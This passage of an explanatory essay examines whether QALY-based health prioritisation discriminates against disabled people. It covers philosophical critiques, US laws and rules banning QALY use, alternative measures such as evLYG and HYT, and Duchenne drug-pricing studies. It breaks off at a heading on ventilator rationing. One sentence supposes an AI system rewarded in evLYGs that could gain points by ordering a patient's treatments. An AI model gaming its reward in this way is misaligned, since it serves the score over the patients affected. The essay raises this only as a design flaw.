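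This criterion handles both women better than the others do. The resident may be right that she is happy, and right to prefer the institution she knows to another one. But because she has never had a home to give up, her contentment is not evidence that she has what she is owed. Begon discusses a similar case, in which a person with Down's syndrome thinks education is valuable but "not for them" because no school has been inclusive. Making a place available might not be enough, because the person must also be able to imagine taking it. Begon therefore recommends discussion and encouragement alongside new options, but she does not think the state should override people's choices just because their options had been poor.

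The wheelchair user has a wheelchair, an accessible home and a job. She therefore has the capabilities in question, and Begon's test gives no reason to discount what she says. If she were content without a job because no employer would adapt one for her, only that part of her contentment would be justice adaptive. She could be a reliable judge of her happiness and still have a claim against the employers.

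Begon's approach is less convincing for people with the most severe impairments. She lists severe paralysis, like chronic pain, among the conditions that necessarily take away a central capability. She concludes that the preferences of people with these conditions should not decide which capabilities everyone is entitled to, though they may still be good judges of their own interests. But the case of Connie Panzarino, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests that the category is too broad and is at least some evidence about what mobility requires. Panzarino was mostly paralysed and steered her wheelchair by sucking and blowing through a tube. At 42 she ran a private therapy practice, owned her home and van, travelled, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends.

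Begon also sets aside severe cognitive impairment. If the resident had a profound intellectual disability, it might be unclear what she understood by an offer of a flat, and her behaviour during a trial stay would be better evidence than her answer to a question. Barnes writes about physical disability and Begon about rational choice, and neither says much about how to weigh that evidence.

Begon notes that her distinction disappears on theories that base what people are owed directly on their welfare. It also disappears when a ministry or an AI system adopts a wellbeing index as its objective, which is why the woman who had learned to live indoors came second for a lift. To accept the resident's contentment as sincere and still give her a claim to a home of her own, the ministry would have to record whether she has ever had the choice, which the index leaves out.

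## Alice and Beth: choosing whom to save

Even if disabled people supplied every quality weight and everyone trusted the results, anyone who maximized QALYs would still save a nondisabled person before someone with a weight below 1, all else being equal. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives the example of Valentina and Deepak, who both need a liver transplant and would live 20 more years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy, while Deepak is paraplegic, with a quality weight of 0.55.

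Valentina: 20 × 1 = 20 QALYs

Deepak: 20 × 0.55 = 11 QALYs

Valentina gets the liver. The result is worse for people in states with weights below 0. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider 2021) points out that extending their lives counts as a loss, although people in such states usually consider their lives well worth living. Under the new British weights, extending someone's life by ten years in the worst state would subtract 5.67 QALYs from the total.

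Defenders of QALYs reply that health economists use average figures to compare treatments and almost never choose between individual patients. Nielsen (2022) accepts this in *Disability Discrimination and Patient-Sensitive Health-Related Quality of Life* but argues that a principle is still objectionable if following it fully would mean discriminating. The defenders' reply also wouldn't apply to an AI system that ranked individual patients.

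### Double jeopardy

The best-known version of the complaint is the double jeopardy argument that the philosopher John Harris made in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). An accident leaves a woman with a poor quality of life. When she later needs life-saving treatment, her low quality weight puts her behind other patients, so her first misfortune leads to a second.

Harris accepted that QALYs can help a patient choose between treatments, since someone may well prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But it doesn't follow that one person's healthy year should count for more than another person's three uncomfortable years when only one of them can live. Harris held that a life's value is mainly its value to the person living it, so a health service should save as many lives as it can, whatever their quality or length.

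Alan Williams, an economist who helped develop the QALY, replied in the same journal issue that a given improvement in health is worth the same whoever receives it. Harris also appealed to equality, but he wanted to count people equally rather than gains in health.

Harris's rule is hard to apply consistently. He gave saving lives priority over improving them, except in cases of extreme suffering. John and colleagues object that most people would rather cure a large number of people of lifelong pain than extend one life by a few days. They also ask what counts as saving a life. If Ahmed needs seven procedures to live another 20 years and Belin needs one, it would be odd to credit Ahmed's doctors with saving seven lives.

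In 1995 Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. They imagined self-interested people choosing rules for health care without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone equally likely to be Valentina or Deepak has a 50% chance of survival whichever of them the rule saves, but the survivor has a better life if it saves Valentina. The four argued that the chooser should therefore prefer that rule, and that Deepak cannot call it unjust.

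Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, rejected this defence. He argued that random selection makes everyone eligible for survival, whereas QALYs make only half of the people eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, answered that a 100% chance of a 50% chance is still a 50% chance. They were right about that, but John and colleagues have a better objection, which is that the chooser is really choosing between whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40, would live another 40 years if treated, and have always had the same quality of life. The chooser then faces these lifetime totals:

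| Rule | If nondisabled | If disabled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the nondisabled patient | 80 QALYs | 22 QALYs | 51 QALYs |
| Save the disabled patient | 40 QALYs | 44 QALYs | 42 QALYs |

The first rule has the higher average, but it could leave someone with a life that is both short and difficult. A cautious chooser could reasonably prefer the second rule, whose worst result is 40 QALYs instead of 22. The argument therefore works only for people who already think it rational to maximize the average.

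The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose argument Nielsen discusses, starts from the options each patient has. If Deepak can only have a life at 0.55 or die, he may want that life as much as Valentina wants hers, and be willing to pay or suffer as much for it. He could then reject the explanation that the liver is worth more to her. He might also risk his life for a chance of a cure, so wanting to live as he is doesn't show that a cure would be worthless to him. A defender of QALYs can reply that people can want something equally without gaining equally from it.

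Quality weights are only one way that cost-effectiveness can disadvantage disabled people. A disability may also shorten a patient's life expectancy or make a treatment less effective or more expensive. According to Nielsen, the philosopher Dan Brock objects to giving disabled patients lower priority because of either quality or length of life. Brock argues that equally effective treatments should be valued equally, so if a diabetes drug works as well for a blind patient as for a sighted one, blindness should not affect who gets it.

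### The QALY trap

Raising every weight to 1 would treat Valentina and Deepak equally, but it would leave no credit for a cure, as the GBD's person trade-off showed. This conflict between treating people equally and valuing cures is the QALY trap.

John and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond QALYs, because it follows from three claims that many people accept:

1. Saving a disabled person's life is as valuable as saving a nondisabled person's.
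2. Saving a disabled person and curing her is better than saving her without a cure.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

Together these imply that saving and curing a disabled person is better than saving a nondisabled person, even though either way one person survives in full health and another dies.

The mere-difference view weakens the second claim for some disabilities. John and colleagues think a deaf person in an inclusive setting may do as well as anyone else, but find this hard to believe of people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which causes gradual loss of movement and early death. Peter Ubel and colleagues proposed treating life-saving and cures as separate decisions, giving no extra credit when a treatment that saves a life also cures. A health service would then pay more for two treatments,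 one that saves a patient and one that cures her, than for a single treatment that does both.

Kamm gives up the third claim. If doctors can save a healthy patient, save an ill patient who will stay ill, or save and cure another ill patient, she would exclude the patient who will stay ill and toss a coin between the other two. John and colleagues imagine this in an emergency room. Staff are about to toss a coin between Healthy and Unhealthy when Needy arrives, an ill patient they could both save and cure. They send Unhealthy away and toss the coin between Healthy and Needy, and Healthy wins. Unhealthy has lost an even chance of survival because Needy arrived, even though the staff didn't treat Needy.

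### Three treatments for two patients

In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord argue that every way of setting priorities has problems of this kind. In their example, Alice and Beth are healthy 20-year-olds who catch a disease that will soon kill them. Doctors can treat only one, and the treatments have different results. The QALYs below use a weight of 0.5 for blindness, a value Beckstead and Ord describe as common.

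| Option | Result | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| X | Alice lives 45 years, blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth lives 60 years, blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth lives 35 years, sighted | 35 |

After much research and thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Consider the options two at a time:

- X is better than Z if blindness must not count against Alice, because she would live 45 years and Beth only 35.
- Z is better than Y because Beth prefers it and the choice makes no difference to Alice.
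- Y is better than X because both patients would be blind and Beth would live 15 years longer.

Each judgment seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so every option is worse than one of the others. Someone willing to pay a penny for each improvement could move from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, ending up with the original option and three pennies poorer. No formula that gives each outcome a fixed score can produce all three judgments, because X would have to score higher than Z, Z higher than Y, and Y higher than X. An AI system that maximizes such a score must therefore violate at least one of the three principles.

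Under a rule based on rights, a patient could die because of an accident to a drug she didn't want. The rule gives the right to treatment to the patient who could gain the most years, and she then chooses which treatment to have. Beth wins that right because Y would give her the most extra years, but she chooses Z. Beckstead and Ord imagine a doctor about to inject Beth with Z when the vial of Y falls off the table and breaks. With only X and Z left, Alice has the stronger claim, so the doctor treats Alice instead and Beth dies.

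Lotteries don't solve the problem either. To respect all three judgments, the doctor would have to give Y a better chance than X, Z a better chance than Y, and X a better chance than Z, which is impossible. Beckstead and Ord conclude that maximizing QALYs, which means choosing Z and accepting the discrimination, is substantially more plausible than its critics suggest.

John and colleagues doubt that Beth's preference matters that much. They argue that denying her Z violates her autonomy only if she has a right to it, and the question is who should get the scarce treatment. This is a good reply when the choice is between Beth and Alice, but once the doctors have decided to treat Beth, giving her Y instead of Z would help nobody.

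The QALY ranking also depends on the low weight for blindness. At a weight of about 0.8, equivalent to the GBD's 2013 weight, X is worth 36 QALYs, Y 48 and Z still 35. If Beth wanted Z anyway, a system that counted QALYs and respected her choice would produce the same cycle, even though its QALY count included the effect of blindness.

### What causes the cycle

Davies, in *Bursting Bubbles?*, reaches this conclusion with a second pair of patients. Doctors can give Chris 60 years of life, blind, or treat Don, who could have either 55 years blind or 35 years sighted. Don prefers the longer life. With blindness at 0.5, the options are worth:

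A (Chris, 60 years blind): 30 QALYs

B (Don, 55 years blind): 27.5 QALYs

C (Don, 35 years sighted): 35 QALYs

By QALYs, C is better than A and A is better than B. But Don prefers B to C, which completes a cycle. Davies infers that the problem comes from a tension between respecting patients' preferences and measuring benefits in a way that those preferences don't fully determine, not from the rule against disability discrimination.

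The two measures support this diagnosis. Counting only years ranks Alice and Beth's options Y, X, Z, and counting QALYs with blindness at 0.5 ranks them Z, Y, X. Both orders are consistent, and a cycle appears only when a patient can overrule the measure. Beckstead and Ord's preferred system seems to avoid a cycle because Beth happens to want the treatment with the most QALYs. A health service could also avoid cycles by ignoring patients' preferences, but few people would want to be treated that way.

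Davies suggests comparing only the treatments that patients would choose. That leaves X and Z, and if blindness doesn't count, Alice wins by 45 years to 35. But this gives Beth a reason to lie. If she says she prefers Y, she will get 60 years of life instead of dying.

This rule could harm Beth even if she is honest. If X and Y were the only treatments, she would win by 60 years to 45. If Z, which she likes better, were then discovered, she would lose and die. But a QALY system that compared only preferred treatments would harm Don in the same way. He would be chosen over Chris if C were his only option, but not once B became available. Davies therefore seems right that ignoring disability adds no special disadvantage. That removes much of the reason to give up disabled people's claim to equal treatment rather than another principle.

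### Giving priority to people who have had less

John and colleagues propose a moderate form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They judge how badly off someone is over their whole life. In their example, Cecile and Roberto are both 40 and would each live another 40 years if treated. Cecile is in full health, and Roberto has had a condition with a quality weight of 0.5 since birth.

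| Choice | Cecile's lifetime QALYs | Roberto's lifetime QALYs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Cecile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Treat Roberto | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Maximizing the total saves Cecile. John and colleagues think a moderate prioritarian would probably save Roberto, because the result is more equal and he has had less. If treatment gave him only four more years, they would save Cecile.

Whether giving priority to worse-off people means saving Roberto depends on the formula. A simple one adds up the logarithms of people's lifetime QALYs, so doubling anyone's total is equally valuable. This ranks outcomes by the product of the two totals, and the result is a tie, because treating Cecile gives 80 × 20 = 1,600 and treating Roberto gives 40 × 40 = 1,600. Adding up square roots instead gives less priority to the worse off and favours treating Cecile. To save Roberto, policymakers would have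 to favour worse-off people more strongly than the logarithmic formula does.

The proposal does nothing for Alice in the original case. She and Beth have each had 20 healthy years, so neither has been worse off, and the doctors choose Z just as they would by maximizing QALYs. If Alice had been blind since birth, with 10 QALYs so far, the logarithmic formula would save her:

Treat Alice: 32.5 × 20 = 650

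Treat Beth with Z: 10 × 55 = 550

If Alice had been blind for only five years, it would save Beth, by about 963 to 800. People who have recently become disabled therefore get little protection, a drawback that John and colleagues accept.

Their method also requires information about people's past quality of life, which may be intrusive to collect. They reply that QALY calculations already require forecasts of future quality of life, which are less certain than facts about the past.

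### Asking where the disadvantage comes from

In *Considering Quality of Life while Repudiating Disability Injustice*, Persad (2019) would first ask why a condition makes life worse. His Pathways Approach ignores losses caused by other people's aversions or by policies that unjustly deprive disabled people, if counting those losses would set disabled people back. It still counts losses that nobody can prevent, such as severe pain, and losses that society could prevent only by treating others unfairly.

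Persad takes the idea from *Palmore v. Sidoti*, a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to let other people's racial prejudice justify taking a child from her mother, even though the prejudice might harm the child. By the same reasoning, a hospital shouldn't give a disabled patient lower priority because employers or strangers treat her badly.

For example, ten years at a quality weight of 0.8 are normally worth 8 QALYs. If half of the lost quality comes from bias or unjust policy, Persad adds it back and counts 9. He does not class blindness with coma or severe pain as unavoidably bad, so part of the quality lost to blindness could be added back too. Adding back half would raise the weight for blindness from 0.5 to 0.75, making X worth 33.75, Y worth 45 and Z worth 35. The doctors could then treat Beth and let her choose Z without creating a cycle. But if more than about 56% of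 the loss came from exclusion, X would be worth more than Z and the cycle would return.

Alice's survival would therefore depend on a percentage that is very hard to estimate. Persad suggests relying on disabled people's testimony and on experts who study how disability leads to disadvantage. However, the approach does stop past exclusion from counting against saving someone, which better ratings cannot do.

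Patients with unavoidable pain would still have lower priority, though Persad suggests that John and colleagues' method could help them. Cures also pose a problem, because Persad ignores unjust losses only when that helps disabled people. Each year of life for the patient in his example could count as 0.9 healthy years when doctors decide whether to save her, and a cure could add 0.2 when they decide whether to cure her. Saving her and then curing her would count as 1.1 healthy years per year lived, much like the double counting under Ubel and colleagues' proposal.

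### Judging treatment from the patient's side

Nielsen proposes leaving a disability out of the calculation when it has nothing to do with the illness or the patient's response to treatment. This patient-sensitive account measures how well a treatment deals with the illness from the patient's perspective. If two patients would each live 60 more years and one has a disability with a weight of 0.9, the standard calculation gives them 60 and 54 QALYs. Nielsen's account gives both 60. A pill that cured the disability would still have value, because the disability would then be the condition being treated.

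In the original case, blindness results from the disease the doctors are treating, so it can still count against Alice, and Beth gets Z. If Alice was already blind for another reason, her 45 years count in full, while Beth's loss of sight still reduces the value of Y. The scores are 45 for X, 30 for Y and 35 for Z, so Alice lives and there is no cycle. But Alice's 45 years of life with blindness count for more than Beth's 60. Nielsen could answer that treatment returns Alice to the life she had, while Y costs Beth her sight. Beckstead and Ord would call this ranking a preference for the smaller benefit.

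Mosquera (2023), in *QALYs, Disability Discrimination, and the Role of Adaptation*, argues that using patients' own health ratings could still give disabled people lower priority. Someone who has adapted to one disability may adapt more easily to a new illness, which Mosquera calls double adaptation. Suppose a disabled patient and a nondisabled patient both rate their health at 1 and then catch the same illness. The disabled patient's rating falls to 0.7 and the nondisabled patient's to 0.5. If treatment returns both to 1, the nondisabled patient appears to gain more and gets priority, although both had the same illness. Measuring how close each patient comes to full recovery doesn't reliably help, because an adapted patient may also report less improvement after treatment.

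A new illness may also affect an ability that a disability has already limited. A wheelchair user who develops arthritis in her legs may report no change in her health, even though untreated arthritis could cause medical problems later. Mosquera acknowledges that nobody knows how common such cases are. They matter most for treatments that relieve illness, because a patient who doesn't get a life-saving treatment dies rather than living in a state she has adapted to.

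Nielsen's account also does not adjust for differences in life expectancy. If paraplegia meant that Deepak would live 15 years after a transplant instead of 20, Valentina would get the liver because treating her would produce 20 QALYs rather than 15. Nielsen leaves open whether that is fair. Kamm thinks length of life is easier to justify than quality of life as a reason for choosing between patients, while Brock objects to using either.

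## The American bans on QALYs and the measures proposed instead

Philosophers are still looking for a formula that treats Valentina and Deepak equally and still counts cures as valuable. Meanwhile, since 2010, American lawmakers have barred a growing number of health programmes from valuing a disabled person's added years below anyone else's, and have left economists to find a measure that complies.

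### What the laws forbid

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, Barack Obama's health insurance law, contains two relevant rules. Under one, the federal health secretary may use research that compares treatments, but not in a way that values extending the life of "an elderly, disabled, or terminally ill individual" below extending other people's lives. The other, quoted in AAKP, bans using a "dollars-per-quality adjusted life year" as a threshold, along with any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". A ceiling like NICE's would therefore be illegal in Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

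The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) urged Congress to extend the ban to Medicaid. The council is an independent federal agency that advises the president and Congress. The report cited interviews with advocates and bioethicists, published ethical arguments, and patients abroad who could not get drugs their health systems had refused to fund. Those refusals are weak evidence on their own, since any system with a limited budget turns down some drugs. The council conceded that no single alternative does everything a QALY does.

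The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate the prices of certain drugs and barred its negotiators from using evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life "as of lower value". Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, note that this restriction echoes the earlier law. But the National Council on Disability pointed out in *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (November 2022) that state Medicaid programmes and the companies that negotiate drug prices for private insurers could still consult QALY-based assessments.

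In May 2024, HHS, which had refused Oregon's plan in 1992, closed much of the Medicaid gap with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. Section 504 bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Under *Value assessment methods* (2024), 45 CFR 84.57, recipients of that money may not use a measure or tool that gives less value to extending a person's life "on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal chance of getting it.

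The provision also applies to tools that a recipient uses "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a hospital can't avoid it by licensing software from a vendor. It would seem to cover an AI system that ranks patients for treatment by QALYs. If a federally funded hospital had one liver for Valentina and Deepak, it could not use Deepak's weight of 0.55 to deny him the liver.

The provision doesn't stop anyone from calculating QALYs, and it doesn't cover treatments that improve life without lengthening it. Its text is also unclear about how it applies when a disability shortens a patient's life expectancy after treatment. A hospital that counted 15 years for Deepak and 20 for Valentina could argue that it had valued every year equally.

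In February 2024 the House voted 211 to 208, on party lines, for a simpler ban that would prohibit QALYs in federal health programmes. According to Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments*, the bill's main Republican backer, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, spoke of her son, who has Down syndrome. The Biden administration opposed the bill, pointing to the existing bans in Medicare, and the bill did not become law. In June 2025 Representatives Cammack and Hern reintroduced the proposal as the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, which would ban QALYs "and similar measures" in decisions on coverage and payment. The House referred it to two committees.

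### The lawsuit over the 2024 rule

AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026) reports that 17 states sued over the 2024 rule in September 2024. The objection that lasted was to another part of the rule, which requires that disabled people be served in ordinary community settings rather than institutions where that is appropriate. But the states that stayed in the case asked the court to strike down the whole rule, which would have removed 84.57 too.

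By the summer of 2026 only five states remained in the lawsuit. In June the Justice Department concluded that federal law imposes no such duty on states, and HHS, the defendant, then settled with the five. The State of Texas et al. and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists each passage the two sides wanted the judge to remove. All of these passages concern the "most integrated setting" for services, and section 84.57 is not among them.

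The judge approved the settlement on 23 September 2026. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a statement by a disability law centre and its allies, confirms that the order leaves the rest of the rule in place. Hess (2026), in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions*, adds that the order applies in every state and closes the case.

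So Section 84.57 remains in effect, though the judge did not consider whether it is valid. Its practical force also depends on HHS, which has just declined to defend another part of the same rule.

### Two ways to count added years equally

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, introduced the equal value of life years gained (evLYG) in 2018. Researchers at the University of Washington proposed health years in total (HYT) soon afterwards. ISPOR's *Introducing "Health Years in Total* (2020), an announcement from the society whose journal published the proposal, promised that it would overcome limitations of both QALYs and equal-value measures. For a treatment that lengthens life, the formulas are:

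evLYG = years of life added + (years the patient would have lived anyway × rise in quality weight)

HYT = years of life added + (all years lived with the treatment × rise in quality weight)

If the rise differs from year to year, the analyst calculates each year separately. For a treatment that doesn't lengthen life, both measures give the same result as QALYs.

Suppose a woman has a condition with a quality weight of 0.5 and will live ten more years with her current care. The table compares three treatments for her with one that gives a nondisabled man ten more years in full health.

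| Result of treatment | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives ten more years, at 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| She lives ten more years, at 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| She lives no longer, but her ten years rise from 0.5 to 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| He lives ten more years, at 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both substitutes do what the laws require, because her ten added years at 0.5 count as much as his ten at 1. (ICER multiplies every added year by the general population's average weight, about 0.85, which would turn each 10 in its column into 8.5.)

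The evLYG achieves this by ignoring the quality of the added years. It gives the same score to ten more years at a quality of 0.5 and ten more at 0.9, although a patient would surely prefer the second. It can even favour a treatment that nobody wants, such as one that gives ten more years at 0.5 over one that gives nine in full health. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a proof that any ranking based on equal value can conflict in this way with what every patient prefers.

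According to the National Council on Disability's 2022 brief, a disability organization objected that the evLYG gives no value to better quality of life, and health economists answered that it does. The table shows that each was partly right, since the measure counts an improvement during years the patient would have lived anyway but not during the added years.

HYT does count improvements in quality of life during the added years, so the nine healthy years score 13.5 and the ten years at 0.5 score 10. But the woman's ten years at 0.9 score 14, while the man's ten years in full health score only 10. HYT therefore leads to the conclusion of the QALY trap, that saving a disabled person and improving her health is better than saving a nondisabled person. It also requires someone to estimate what the woman's quality of life would have been in years when, without the treatment, she would have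 been dead.

Both substitutes shift priority away from treatments that improve life without extending it. In QALYs, raising a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years counts as 4, and extending her life by ten years at 0.5 counts as 5. With either substitute, the improvement still counts as 4, but the extension counts as 10. If the budget is fixed, some of the money used to give equal treatment to people who need to be kept alive would otherwise have gone to people with conditions like blindness or depression, many of whom are also disabled.

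### Gains that don't add up

Lakdawalla and Doctor object to both measures mainly because their results depend on what a new treatment replaces. The same woman can illustrate this. Imagine that medicine eventually gives her 20 years at 0.9 instead of ten at 0.5, through one treatment or through two that arrive one after the other:

| Route to 20 years at 0.9 | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
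| One treatment does both | 13 | 14 | 18 |
| Longer life, then better quality | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Better quality, then longer life | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

She ends up with the same life in every row, and the QALY total stays at 13, but the other totals vary between 14 and 18. This inconsistency is awkward for a committee that judges one drug at a time. It would be more serious for an AI system that was rewarded in evLYGs or HYTs at each step, because the system could score four extra points by extending her life before improving it.

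Losses cause a related problem. In Lakdawalla and Doctor's formulas, both measures revert to QALYs when a change shortens life. Giving the woman ten more years at 0.5 therefore adds 10 points, but taking them away subtracts only 5, whereas taking ten years from the man subtracts 10. Since 84.57 covers withdrawing a service as well as providing it, a hospital that used the formulas this way might break the rule they were meant to satisfy. An analyst could avoid this by always measuring upwards from the shorter life.

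Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), a method that Lakdawalla helped develop. It takes account of the patient's health before the illness. *Measuring the Budget Impact of Nondiscriminatory Cost-Effectiveness* describes a "disability adjustment factor", which is 1 for people who were in perfect health and higher for people who were already disabled. In the simplest version, the factor for someone whose health was rated 0.5 before she fell ill is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Each added year at 0.5 then counts as 0.5 × 2 = 1. The factor stays the same throughout, so her total gain doesn't depend on the order of the treatments. But Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that GRACE prevents discrimination only under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. The factor also doubles the value of improving her health, so ten added years at 0.9 would count as 18.

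All these measures normally use the same kind of quality weights as QALYs. *Drug Cost-Effectiveness Assessments Require Standards for Rigor and Inclusion* objects that the EQ-5D asks about a person's "usual activities". Someone whose illness has long kept her at home may report no trouble with her usual activities, and so appear to have little to gain from treatment. The substitutes change the value of an added year but don't correct this error.

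The National Council on Disability also describes methods that avoid a common unit. Germany's efficiency frontier compares a new drug only with existing drugs for the same condition, using outcomes specific to that condition. The method therefore never ranks a blind patient against a sighted one with another disease. But it can't help a health service divide money between diseases, and the first drug for a condition has no existing drug to be compared with. An AI system that had to choose between patients with different illnesses would still need another rule.

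### Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Two studies have tested how QALYs affect the price of a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Both used hypothetical treatments and a published ICER model. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) compared five-year-olds who could walk with 13-year-olds who no longer could. The treatment delayed decline and death equally in both groups. At thresholds of $150,000 per QALY or more, the highest cost-effective price was 98% lower for the older children. At thresholds of $100,000 or less, no treatment counted as cost-effective for them, even if it was free and stopped the disease indefinitely.

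The model's quality weights, listed in *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues, 2026), help to explain this. The weight is 0.73 for a child in the early stage and 0.21 after the child loses the ability to walk, although children at that later stage can usually eat, write and use a computer, and generally go to school. Ten years of stable health at the later stage count as only 2.1 QALYs, before any discount for the future.

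Sedita and colleagues then separated the benefits. One imaginary treatment delayed both decline and death by ten years, another delayed only decline, and a third delayed only death. These are the results for the five-year-olds at $100,000 per unit of benefit:

| | Delays both | Delays decline only | Delays death only |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 4.62 | 3.38 | 0.88 |
| Change in cost of other care | +$81,317 | −$109,694 | +$218,901 |
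| Highest yearly price, using QALYs | $18,911 | $29,338 | −$6,506 |
| Highest yearly price, using evLYG | $33,359 | $29,338 | $9,739 |

On the QALY-based prices, a drug is worth less if it also keeps the child alive. Sedita and colleagues present this as a fault of QALY-based analysis, but the QALYs themselves rank the treatments sensibly, with 4.62 for delaying both and 3.38 for delaying decline alone. The reversal comes from the cost of care. The yearly price is roughly:

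(QALYs gained × $100,000 − extra cost of other care) ÷ years on treatment

A child who lives longer needs more years of expensive care, and the model counts that cost against the drug. If the model left out the cost of other care, the treatment that delays both would have the higher price, about $22,900 a year compared with $22,100.

The low weights still matter, because a treatment that only delays death has a negative price with QALYs but a positive one with the evLYG. At $50,000 per unit, however, the price is negative even with the evLYG. Valuing everyone's added years equally therefore doesn't stop a disabled person's care costs from counting against saving her. It is also unclear whether 84.57 would prevent this, because an analyst who subtracts those costs could say that the value of the added years had not changed.

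### Nine analyses out of eleven

The best recent evidence for the defence comes from Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* They modelled five scenarios in which a treatment changed the quality or length of life of disabled and nondisabled patients by different amounts. They searched a registry of cost-effectiveness studies for analyses that matched these scenarios and found 11, on diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11, the results were at least as favourable for the disabled group. They conclude that QALYs do not inherently disadvantage disabled patients in the cases they examined.

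QALYs do not always work against disabled people, because someone in worse health often has more to gain. If a drug raises a disabled patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, and a nondisabled patient's from 0.9 to 1 for the same period, the disabled patient gains 2 QALYs and the nondisabled patient gains 1.

Eleven analyses are a small sample, though, and the researchers chose them to match their scenarios. An analysis could also count among the nine because the disabled group gained more QALYs, because each QALY cost less, or because the treatment was both better and cheaper than the alternative. Disabled patients therefore didn't necessarily gain more QALYs in all nine.

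The main charge against QALYs concerns patients with a permanent impairment who need life-extending treatment for an unrelated illness. *Does a patient's health potential affect the social valuation of health services?* calls this the most widely discussed case. Arthritis, diabetes and kidney disease can themselves disable people, so studies of treatments for them don't test it. The result for Deepak and Valentina follows from multiplying the same 20 years by different weights, so no collection of published studies could change it.

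Ma and colleagues found that the differences in their scenarios came from changes in quality and length of life rather than from systematic bias. The same is true of Deepak's case, but this doesn't answer the objection, since critics deny that his quality-of-life weight should affect whether he gets the liver. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) said the study showed no evidence of inherent disadvantage, but didn't mention that this finding was limited to the cases examined. The Duchenne results and the nine favourable analyses are compatible, because QALYs can favour disabled people when a treatment improves their health and count against them when it keeps them alive.

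### Who gains from a ban

Drug companies have a financial interest in this dispute because a buyer who knows how many QALYs a drug provides can set a maximum price and refuse to pay more. In the House debate, the Democrat Frank Pallone argued that the ban would undermine efforts to lower drug prices and give companies grounds to challenge those efforts in court. The Biden administration called the ban a backdoor attempt to weaken public health work. Tony Coelho, a former Democratic congressman and a main sponsor of the Americans with Disabilities Act, supported the ban, arguing that QALYs lead insurers to give lower priority to people with conditions like ALS and sickle cell disease.

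For the hypothetical Duchenne drug that delays both decline and death, replacing QALYs with the evLYG raises the highest acceptable price by 76%. Sedita and her co-authors are employees or consultants of Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs, so their choice of hypothetical treatments deserves some suspicion. But the low weights came from ICER, which does not sell drugs.

The campaigners' funding is harder to trace. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC) is a coalition that opposes one-number measures of value. Its *Understanding Alternative Methods and Metrics for Value Assessment* finds drawbacks in every substitute but doesn't name the coalition's funders. The National Council on Disability is a public body, but people who already opposed QALYs helped write its 2019 report, which it produced through an agreement with DREDF and with help from staff of the Autistic Self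 Advocacy Network. Their involvement is a reason to check the report's evidence, but disabled people's organizations objected to Oregon's list long before the current fight over drug prices.

Pallone's argument is strongest against a ban that also covers "similar measures", because such a ban could leave public programmes with no agreed way to refuse a high price. It is weaker against a rule like 84.57, which still lets buyers use a measure that counts added years equally. A buyer could adopt the evLYG and lower what it pays per unit to keep total spending unchanged. Deepak's added years would then count as much as Valentina's, but the buyer would pay less for a drug that only relieved pain.

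## Ventilator rationing in the COVID-19 pandemic

Counting every added year equally doesn't help a disabled patient if a hospital predicts that she will die even with a ventilator. In early 2020, American states and hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and many had written rules for who would get one. The rules generally contained no quality weights, though *No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) notes that Michigan's guidelines suggested that decision makers might consider DALYs. Disability organizations still objected, because the predictions behind the rules could treat an impairment as a sign that a patient was likely to die.

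### What the protocols contained

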